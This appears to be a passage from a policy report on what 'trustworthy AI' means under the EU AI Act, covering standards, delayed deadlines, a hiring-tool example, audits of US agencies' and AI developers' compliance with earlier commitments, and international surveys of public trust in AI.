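A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes it planned and documented from the start. VDE, a German engineering association that tests and certifies products, notes that the Commission can extend outside assessment to other high-risk areas without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

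The CE marking therefore reflects different checks on different systems. On a face recognition system, it may mean that an independent "notified body" examined the technical file, while on exam-marking software it means that the seller examined its own file and found it satisfactory. The letters are the same in both cases, but if a notified body was involved, its identification number should appear beside them.

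### Standards, and what engineers mean by "trustworthiness"

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy". The EU leaves the definition of "appropriate" to technical standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

The engineers who write these standards already had a definition of trustworthiness from ISO and IEC: the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The 2022 ISO and IEC standard on AI terminology adds that the relevant characteristics depend on the context, and that the word can describe products, services, data and, where governance is concerned, organisations.

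The most useful part of this definition is "verifiable", because it excludes a company's unsupported claim that its system is good. "Stakeholders' expectations" is more troublesome, because those expectations can conflict and the definition doesn't rank them. An employer may expect hiring software to process applications quickly, while applicants expect someone to read theirs. The definition is also easier to meet when the public expects little from AI. EU law avoids this problem by setting some requirements regardless of what stakeholders want.

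ISO standards and the Act also differ on risk. ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could manage that risk well by buying insurance against lawsuits. Under Article 9 of the Act, it has to reduce the risk to the people its system might harm. International standards therefore need changes before they can support the Act, and a certificate for an ISO standard gives no presumption of compliance unless the EU has also accepted that standard as a harmonised standard.

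In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. A draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025. Other planned standards cover risk management, bias, data quality and cybersecurity. The legislators left "trustworthy" undefined, but a form of the word may appear in the title of another planned standard, the "AI trustworthiness framework", which covers logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

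The standards were still unpublished in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Without standards to apply, a company selling face recognition would have to go to a notified body for assessment. A company selling hiring software could still assess itself, but with less guidance on what a good assessment looks like.

### The dates now in force

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying both until the Commission had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or until a final deadline at the latest. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which they set in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before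 the first of these rules would have applied.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot; enforcement powers for national authorities |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; generative systems sold before August 2026 must mark their output |
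| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The legislators attributed the delay mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems. Governments and standards bodies were responsible for both failures, but companies gained the extra time. People affected by high-risk systems will wait 16 months longer for protection from systems in the Annex III areas and a year longer for protection from AI in products. National Law Review warned companies not to treat the change as a broad pause, because other parts of the Act still apply.

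The amendment also softened some duties. Under the original Article 4, companies had to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge to use AI sensibly. They now have to "support the development" of that literacy, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. In principle, a regulator could have tested staff against the old wording. Under the new wording, a company that offers a reasonable course has probably complied, even if its staff learn nothing from it.

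The changes to the Act strengthened other duties. The new bans on intimate images cover systems built to produce them, and also general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The first recital still lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" as an aim of the Act, and none of the changes required a new definition of "trustworthy".

### Does "trustworthy" mean "acceptably risky"?

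Laux and colleagues argue that in its 2021 proposal, some of whose text has since changed, the Commission treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". They point out that the Commission banned practices whose risk was "unacceptable", allowed high-risk systems if the remaining risk was acceptable, and presented the check on those systems as the way to ensure they were trustworthy. The White Paper did not use the idea of acceptable risk, but the 2019 expert group had, for example when it asked developers to prevent "unacceptable harm".

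They see four problems with this.

Under the proposal, developers would mostly decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they are the wrong people to do it. They profit from selling the system, and the decision depends on values as well as facts. Engineers can measure how often a system wrongly flags a family for benefit fraud, but they aren't trained to judge how many wrongly accused families are too many. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and several authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

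Some critics argue that a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable systems is a poor measure of trustworthiness, which has to be earned continually through controls, communication and accountability. They therefore think it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it.

The AI Act itself needs public trust. Research on other technologies finds that people who trust the bodies managing a risk are more willing to accept it, though it is unclear which causes which. If trust in institutions comes first, the Commission's rules won't reassure citizens who distrust the Commission. If acceptance of the technology comes first, citizens' own view of the risk matters, but the Act relies on the judgment of experts.

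Notified bodies, the outside organisations that check AI systems, may favour the providers they assess. Like any auditor whom a developer pays, they have a reason to be lenient, because providers pay their fees and can choose among them.

The objection about who judges the risk is the strongest, and it still applies after the later changes. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. Public bodies and certain other deployers must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it. But the provider still decides first whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act doesn't require anyone to consult the people who will bear it.

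The objection to a sharp line is weaker, because the proposal already described risk management as a continuous process over a system's whole life, and Article 9 keeps this. The CE marking is a yes-or-no answer, but the provider's duties continue after applying it. Under Article 82, authorities can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The provider's judgment that the risks are acceptable is therefore provisional, although it stands unless an authority investigates and overrules it.

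Other lawyers have proposed meanings for "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls the Commission's approach unworkable. It recommends that providers weigh costs and benefits and ask what is reasonable, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable" through the safety-law principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means that an employer must keep reducing a danger until the expense or effort of a further step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

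That test would make a company's decision easier to challenge. If a provider could halve the number of missed tumours by spending a small part of its profit on better training data, the remaining risk would not be acceptable. The test works less well for rights, because there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of a wrongful accusation of fraud.

### The environment around the system

Ho and Caals, who write mainly about digital health, read the Act more favourably. They argue that the EU is building an "epistemic environment of trust", in which people can reasonably depend on AI without investigating each system. Few patients have the skill and time to assess a diagnostic program, so they rely on signs that somebody else has done it.

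Ho and Caals call the Act's requirements "proxies of trustworthiness". A risk assessment, a technical file or a human overseer stands in for what the patient wants to know, which is whether the AI system can be trusted. The Act divides the work of finding this out among providers, deployers, member states and EU bodies, much as a hospital divides care among doctors, nurses and pharmacists. On this account, trustworthiness is a quality of the whole arrangement and not necessarily of the AI system itself.

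They draw on the philosopher J. Adam Carter, who treats trusting and responding to trust as performances that can succeed or fail. Cooperation works when one side trusts well and the other responds well. They judge the cooperation by how well it achieves its aim, so they do not need to ask whether a program has goodwill.

The proxies vary with the risk, and Ho and Caals expect the standard ones to fall short in some settings, particularly *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies try out new AI under an authority's supervision, and tests under real conditions before a product is on sale. The usual evidence doesn't exist yet there, so the participants have to negotiate as they learn. Ho and Caals call the resulting trust "participatory". Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, and the 2026 amendment extended real-world testing to more products.

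Ho and Caals are more convincing on the Act's design, because a patient's protection does come from many people doing separate jobs. But a proxy is useful only if it is closely connected to what it stands for. A thermometer is a good proxy for fever because nobody with an interest in the reading controls it, whereas a company that writes its own risk assessment and awards itself a CE marking controls both. Laux and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to an environment as much as to a single system.

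The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Laux and colleagues conclude that the institutions around a judgment of acceptability may influence citizens' trust more than the judgment itself, and they want independent intermediaries. Ho and Caals would presumably count such intermediaries as part of the environment. The papers disagree over whether the Act provides enough of them, and for most Annex III systems it provides none before the product is on sale. That leaves the national authorities, whose powers date from August 2026. Data Protection Report notes that, in practice, enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its authority.

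### A worked example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. A woman who spent five years at home with her children applies to be a store manager. The tool ranks her near the bottom, and she hears nothing. In a later test, the tool shortlists 30 per cent of the qualified men and 24 per cent of the qualified women.

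Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists software for filtering job applications as high-risk. A company that ranks applicants by their work history probably couldn't use the exception for listed systems that pose little risk, because the exception excludes profiling and such ranking is likely to count as profiling. A regulator would make different demands under each reading of "trustworthy".

**On the system reading**, the regulator would focus on the tool's results. It could demand separate error rates for men and women, limit the gap to, say, two percentage points, and fine companies that exceeded it.

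The Act covers part of this. The company must test the tool against measures chosen in advance, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An authority could ask for the technical file and the data, order the company to correct the tool or withdraw it, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. But the Act sets no maximum gap between men and women. The authority would have to argue that a six-point gap showed inadequate testing, poor data or an unacceptable remaining risk, and the company could argue the opposite.

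Checking for some biases also requires sensitive data. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to it, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act lets the company use it for this purpose under strict safeguards. Since the 2026 amendment, the supermarket may do so too, but the new article explicitly does not require it to check for bias.

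On the institutional reading, the regulator would examine the two firms' conduct. It could ask who is responsible for the tool, whether anyone with authority reviews its rankings, and how a rejected applicant can object.

The Act is most detailed here. The software company must have a quality management system and give the supermarket usable instructions. The supermarket must appoint a competent person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using the tool. If the ranking led to the woman's rejection and harmed her rights, she could ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision. She could also complain to the authority. A national equality body that suspected discrimination could obtain the documents through the authority, and would keep any existing power to ask the firms for them directly.

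The Act omits several things a strict regulator might want. A private supermarket doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on people's rights before using it, though a public employer does. Neither firm has to consult applicants. The Act gives the woman no compensation, so she would have to sue under discrimination or data protection law. Breaching the duty to explain doesn't carry the Act's €15 million fine, so the penalty for ignoring her would depend on national rules.

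The Act does not require any firm to be trusted, although greater uptake of AI is part of its purpose. Under the attitude reading, the regulator would instead survey applicants and penalise the supermarket if too few trusted the tool. Some of the Act's duties could even reduce trust. The supermarket must tell an applicant that software ranked her, for example, and she may like the company less than if she had never found out.

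| Demand | Reading | Is it in the Act? | Who could be penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool against measures set in advance | System | Yes, Article 9 | Software company |
| Check the training data for bias | System | Yes, Article 10 | Software company |
| Keep the gap between men and women below a fixed limit | System | No | Nobody, for the gap alone |
| Appoint a competent overseer | Institutional | Yes, Article 26 | Supermarket |
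| Tell applicants about the tool | Institutional | Yes, Article 26 | Supermarket |
| Explain a rejection | Institutional | Yes, Article 86, under conditions | Supermarket, under national rules |
| Have an outside body check the tool before sale | Institutional | No, the company checks itself | Nobody |
| Consult applicants about acceptable errors | Institutional | No | Nobody |
| Reach a target for applicants' trust | Attitude | No | Nobody |

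The partner reading has almost no effect on these duties. A Californian company selling the same tool in the EU would get no exemption for being from an allied country. It would have the same duties as a company in Lyon, and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

Most of these demands can't be made yet, because the requirements for hiring software apply only from 2 December 2027. The legislators didn't postpone the duty to explain, but it covers only high-risk systems, and they postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until then the woman must rely on older laws.

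She may have to rely on them for longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's amending regulation, one lawful sale of a given type and model is enough to exempt later copies. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without meeting any of the new requirements, and the supermarket can keep using it.

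## Records of whether governments and companies did what they promised

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how well companies obey them. Researchers and auditors have had to check older promises, most of them weaker. These include American presidents' orders to federal agencies, AI developers' voluntary commitments to follow the Hiroshima code, and governments' adherence to the OECD's Recommendation.

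### American agencies and the orders of 2019 and 2020

In late 2022, three researchers at Stanford University checked whether federal agencies had obeyed Trump's orders of 2019 and December 2020 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, a statute on staffing and guidance for agencies' use of AI. They listed every instruction that somebody "shall" do something, set aside one whose deadline had not passed, and searched for public evidence on the other 45 (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023).

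They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt by counting late reports as done and usually recording the result as unknown where an agency had no duty to publish anything.

| Text | Requirements | Carried out | Not carried out | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
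| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The researchers could confirm about 27 per cent of the requirements, and the share was lowest for the order with "trustworthy" in its title. An agency may still have acted on a requirement marked "unknown", because some instructions only told officials to "consider" or "pursue" something, which may leave no document for an outsider to find.

The 2019 order led to a requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans for regulating AI by May 2021. By November 2022, five of the 41 agencies the researchers thought it covered had done so. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section and was still counted as having published a plan. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, had not published a plan.

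The White House had not said which agencies had to write a plan. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer.

They also looked for the lists of AI uses that the 2020 order required agencies to publish. The result depends on which agencies one thinks the requirement covered.

| Agencies counted | Number | Share without a published list |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 76% |
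| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 62% |
| Those that an earlier study had found using AI | 49 | 47% |

The lowest figure is the fairest, because an agency without AI has nothing to list. Even by that figure, 23 agencies known to use AI had disclosed nothing to the public in the required form.

Some of the published lists had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection had issued six privacy assessments of the face recognition system it uses on travellers and built a website about it, but the system was missing from its department's list. The housing department reported no uses of AI, although the earlier study had found some.

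Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical staff, weak leadership and vague instructions. They do not rule out that agencies felt less bound by an order from a president about to leave office. Their own work may have improved compliance. After they released an early version in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury, published a list or an explanation.

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Its auditors could interview officials, which helped them resolve some of the unknowns. For example, the Stanford researchers could not tell whether the government's personnel office had listed its staff exchange programmes, as the 2020 order required. The office told the auditors that it had compiled the list after asking agencies for data in June 2023.

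According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. Two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI.

The auditors also examined the instruction closest to the order's title, which was to bring each AI system into line with the nine principles or retire it. They recommended that at least six agencies, including the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, draw up a plan to do this. In mid-2024 GAO still listed all six recommendations as open. Homeland Security expected to finish by January 2025, four years after Trump signed the order.

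### What the later inventories show

Congress made the lists of AI uses a legal requirement in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) still cites the 2020 order as one of its legal bases. Across 11 agencies, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

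The White House's Office of Management and Budget counted 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 per cent rather than 105, because it starts from a higher count for 2024, roughly 2,100. It also counts 41 agencies with uses to report, up from 21 in 2023. Nobody knows how much of the growth is new AI and how much is better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the cause was "probably both", and that NASA accounted for some of the growth.

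The lists are weakest for the uses that matter most to the public. Agencies must mark a use as "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for certain consequential decisions, and must then describe how they tested it, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. They marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025. Brookings found that some of the required information on risk was missing for more than 85 per cent of those already deployed. An agency that left an entry blank may have tested its system without recording the test, or may never have tested it.

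Agencies can also avoid these duties by classifying a use differently. Under President Biden, the safeguards covered systems that "control or significantly influence" a decision, a lower threshold than being its principal basis. Brookings matched individual uses across the two years and found that 175 of those flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision, so a system could lose its safeguards without having changed.

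The lists also leave out some uses of AI in ordinary commercial software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify on a form that such uses exist, because OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance. Agencies must still list high-impact uses individually. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the certification.

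The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that responded after the Stanford study. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that it still needed better classifications for high-impact uses and a board to govern its AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### The Hiroshima reports

When the G7 published its code for AI developers in 2023, it had no means of finding out whether anyone followed it. At the G7's request the OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Organisations that develop advanced AI answer a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover six subjects:

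- how the organisation identifies and manages risks
- what it discloses about its systems
- how it governs its own work on AI
- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
- what research on AI safety it supports
- how it advances global interests

The OECD tested the scheme with 20 organisations in 10 countries. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025) says the OECD encourages participants to update their reports every year. The article names ten large companies, all American or Japanese, that promised in advance to report.

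Nineteen organisations had reported under the Hiroshima scheme by April 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) draws on 20 reports, and the OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now gives the first-round total as 25. Those reporting include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also research and educational institutions, so not every report comes from a developer of advanced AI.

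Nobody can calculate what share of developers has reported, because the G7 never listed the organisations its code covers. The Stanford researchers faced a similar problem with federal agencies, but they could start from an official directory. No such directory exists for AI companies, and a developer that ignores the scheme does not appear in the scheme's records.

The OECD (2025) found that many of the organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as red-teaming and AI tools for studying how models behave. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in their contracts (summarised in MLex, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says*, 2025).

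Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reports that the answers varied widely, partly because the form left so much open. This weakens the scheme, which is partly meant to let outsiders compare companies. A firm that describes its tests at length may test more thoroughly than its rivals, or may just have more people to write about them. Hersey also notes that organisations often pointed to EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the practices they described may therefore owe more to European law than to the G7's code.

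The organisations report on themselves, and the OECD says that listing them is neither an endorsement nor a certification. If a company described a safety team that it had since disbanded, the public would probably learn that the team was gone only from an employee or a journalist. Under the AI Act, by contrast, authorities can demand the technical documentation supporting a provider's claims about a high-risk system.

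Participants in the scheme say that writing a report helped them build skills and coordinate internally, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Paula Goldman, the executive responsible for ethical use at the software company Salesforce, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that companies face a patchwork of national rules and need a common framework and language for trusted AI. Salesforce sells AI to businesses and contributed to the second version of the questions, so it has an interest in the scheme's reputation. Reporting can give a company a competitive advantage only if customers read the reports and choose suppliers based on them.

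That second version also invites organisations that use or supply advanced AI without developing it. The OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. The number of reports may well grow, but that will not necessarily mean more of the leading developers have taken part.

### The trial of the European checklist

The European expert group's trial of its checklist is also a record of self-assessment. The Commission wrote in its 2020 White Paper that more than 350 organisations had tested the list and sent comments. They were testing the questions, so their participation proved nothing about their systems. An organisation could discover from the list that nobody was supervising its software and not disclose it.

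The trial helped legislators more than it helped people judge which systems deserved trust. According to the White Paper, the comments showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The AI Act later made all three binding requirements for high-risk systems.

### The OECD's review and its index

The five-year report on the OECD's Recommendation, which the OECD (2024) presented to ministers in May 2024, concludes that governments are carrying it out.

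Most of the evidence comes from the governments themselves. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from adherents to the OECD's AI principles. Of these adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy. The OECD treats this "wealth of policy initiatives" as a sign of commitment to the principles.

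The existence of a policy doesn't show that it works. Under the principle on building skills, for instance, the review mentions scholarships for doctoral students in Australia and school textbooks on AI ethics in Korea. These may be good ideas, but they are not evidence that a Korean hospital's software is safe, or that an Australian who loses a benefit because of an algorithm can find out why. The database also grows when officials report more diligently, so, as with the American inventories, a rising total doesn't necessarily mean more activity.

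In the review, governments that had trouble with the principles said the main difficulty was turning them into "practical, actionable measures". Some asked the OECD for a way to monitor progress, and the review describes national schemes for evaluating AI strategies as still rare. Some of its charts are based on few responses, with seven for the risks that governments see in advanced AI and 17 for the opportunities.

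In 2026 the OECD published an index of how far its member countries have got. It has five components, which match the five policy recommendations to governments:

- investing in AI research
- building a digital ecosystem
- creating a supportive policy environment
- developing skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- cooperating internationally

The score has no component for the Recommendation's five principles, which cover matters such as human rights and safety. A country could raise its score by funding research and training engineers while its police misused face recognition.

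The OECD describes the index as a way to measure "national AI capabilities" as well as progress on the Recommendation, but a country can be capable in AI without its AI being trustworthy. The OECD warns that the index is not a ranking and does not measure implementation in absolute terms. It covers only member countries, so it leaves out non-members that have adhered to the Recommendation, such as Brazil and Singapore.

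### Which promises could be checked

Promises that named an actor, an act and a date were easier to check, though the American figures support this only with a qualification. Lawrence and colleagues tracked 45 requirements and could reach a verdict on 14 of the 26 that had deadlines, but on only five of the 19 that did not. All seven failures they recorded involved requirements with deadlines. This is partly a product of their method, because a requirement without a deadline could not be counted as late.

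The deadlines mainly made it possible to identify agencies that failed to comply, and did not obviously make agencies more likely to comply. The researchers confirmed that agencies had carried out seven of the 26 requirements with deadlines and five of the 19 without, about a quarter in both cases.

A deadline was not enough by itself either, since the status of 12 dated requirements remained unknown. Often the agency could have done the work without publishing anything. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, had no deadline for founding its centre for AI expertise, but anyone could see that it had done so because the law named one agency and one thing for it to create. Outsiders can therefore check a promise only if it names who must act and produces a visible result. They also need a deadline to say that somebody has broken it.

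| Promise | Who had to act | Date | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of AI uses | US agencies, with unclear limits | March 2022, then yearly | In late 2022, 23 of 49 known users of AI had no list; many more agencies publish now |
| Bring AI into line with the 2020 principles or retire it | US agencies with AI that broke them | Within months of each list | At least six agencies lacked a plan in 2023 |
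| Describe safeguards for high-impact AI | US agencies | Yearly | In 2025, over 85% of deployed uses lacked some information |
| Follow the Hiroshima code | Developers of advanced AI, none of them named | None | 25 reports in the first round, written by the organisations themselves |
| Use the European checklist | Any organisation that wished to | None | Over 350 organisations tested the questions |
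| Promote and implement the OECD principles | Adhering governments and AI actors | None | 41 national strategies and 850 initiatives, reported by governments |

The American records look the worst in this table largely because someone could check them. Some developers that signed up to the Hiroshima code may have kept their promises better than the Department of Energy did, and others worse.

Even a perfect compliance record would show only that people had completed certain administrative tasks. That is evidence that the institution is trustworthy, but hardly any evidence that its AI system is. Suppose a veterans' hospital lists a program that predicts which patients are at risk of suicide, and describes its tests, monitoring and appeals process. The program might still miss half of the patients who are in danger, and a hospital that forgot to file anything might be using a better program.

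Lawrence and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures. They call the public steps they tracked "proxies" and warn that these stop being informative if agencies treat them as the goal. They also found that many agencies had published performance benchmarks and evaluation measures for their systems, which the 2020 order did not require. Those entries come closer to being evidence of trustworthiness than anything the agencies had to file.

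## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Agencies and companies could keep all their promises about AI without the public noticing. Officials who want public trust, for its own sake or because of the adoption argument, therefore need to know what people think and why. The adoption argument holds that trustworthy systems lead to trust and that trust leads to use. Researchers can test both steps, and most have done so with questionnaires, which record opinions better than they explain them.

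### Trust in systems

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The international accounting and consulting network KPMG, which sells advice on AI, paid for part of the study. The researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. Baier would probably have called this reliance, since it doesn't require goodwill.

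In one survey, people rated their willingness to trust AI on a seven-point scale. Forty-six per cent were at least somewhat willing, 35 per cent were unwilling, and 19 per cent were neither willing nor unwilling. The headline figure, that 54 per cent of people are "wary", combines the last two groups, although having no firm view is different from refusing to depend on AI.

Trust varied by use, with 52 per cent of respondents willing to trust AI in healthcare but only 42 per cent in human resources, which includes hiring.

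The researchers also asked whether AI systems are trustworthy, and 58 per cent of people thought so. Respondents rated the systems' technical ability (65 per cent) higher than their safety and ethics (52 per cent). More people thought the systems were trustworthy than were willing to trust them. These views are compatible, because a person can believe that a ski instructor is careful and still not want to ski down the mountain.

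In emerging economies, 57 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. National figures ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from the survey method, since the questionnaire was online and half of all respondents had been to university. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment doesn't account for people the survey couldn't reach, such as Nigerians without internet access.

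*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes another difficulty. Many people have heard of AI but never used it, so a question that is easy in one country may be confusing in another. The polling company Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries.

### Trust in companies and regulators

Gillespie and colleagues asked separately how much confidence people had in various bodies to develop and use AI in the public's interest.

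| Body | High confidence, advanced economies | Low confidence, advanced economies | High confidence, emerging economies | Low confidence, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 15% | 58% | 12% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 22% | 47% | 20% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 36% | 55% | 16% |
| Commercial organisations | 23% | 40% | 39% | 25% |
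| Government | 26% | 42% | 39% | 35% |

In advanced economies, more people have low confidence in government than in any other institution surveyed, although governments promise to make AI trustworthy. In emerging economies, people have much more confidence in big technology companies than in government.

Commercial pollsters often use "AI trust" to mean trust in brands. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) measures it mainly by asking whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". This question concerns a company's character, so respondents could base their answers on conduct unrelated to AI, such as the company's tax affairs. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself.

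People also answer differently when asked about regulators. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trusted four possible regulators of AI. They could answer a lot, some, not too much or none, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew, an American research organisation, interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and thousands more in the United States, according to IT-Online. The table gives the median of the countries' figures.

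| Who would regulate AI | Trust them to do it effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These answers seem to depend more on politics than on regulation. In Poland, 61 per cent of people who like the EU trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who dislike it. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of others. Among Americans, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted their own country to regulate AI, a few months after a Republican president revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

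About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians do. Trust in the respondent's own country to do so varies even more. Pew Research Center puts it at 22 per cent in Greece and at two thirds or more in Germany and the Netherlands. All four countries are under the EU's AI Act, so differences this large must come mostly from something other than the law.

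Small changes in wording matter too. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively". According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, Stanford University's AI Index reports that 31 per cent trust their government to do it responsibly, the lowest share of any country compared.

Pew followed its 2025 survey with another between February and June 2026, covering more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trust China more than its rivals to regulate AI. The 2025 survey covered none of these places, so the result doesn't show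 that China has gained trust.

A June 2026 poll in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First suggests that people don't see a country as a "trusted partner" just because they think it leads in AI. Most people thought China was ahead in AI, but it did not rank first for trust, The Next Web reports. Nineteen per cent of people outside the United States said they would not trust an American model.

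### Do people need to trust AI before they use it?

Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trust AI more tend to use it more often, with a correlation of 0.48. Statistically, differences in trust account for a little under a quarter of the variation in use.

Two thirds of the sample used AI at least every few months, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of all respondents used it without being willing to trust it.

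The changes over time are harder to explain with the adoption argument. The Melbourne team had surveyed 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| In 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |
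| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

Trust in AI fell while use grew. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that experience showed people the limits of AI, including its tendency to make things up. If they are right, trust and use affect each other, and some of the decline in trust is an improvement, because people who know a tool's faults can rely on it more sensibly.

More recent American figures show the same pattern, though they come from different samples. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent in November. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, most Americans still had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and trust had declined. Among adults under 30, 47 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier.

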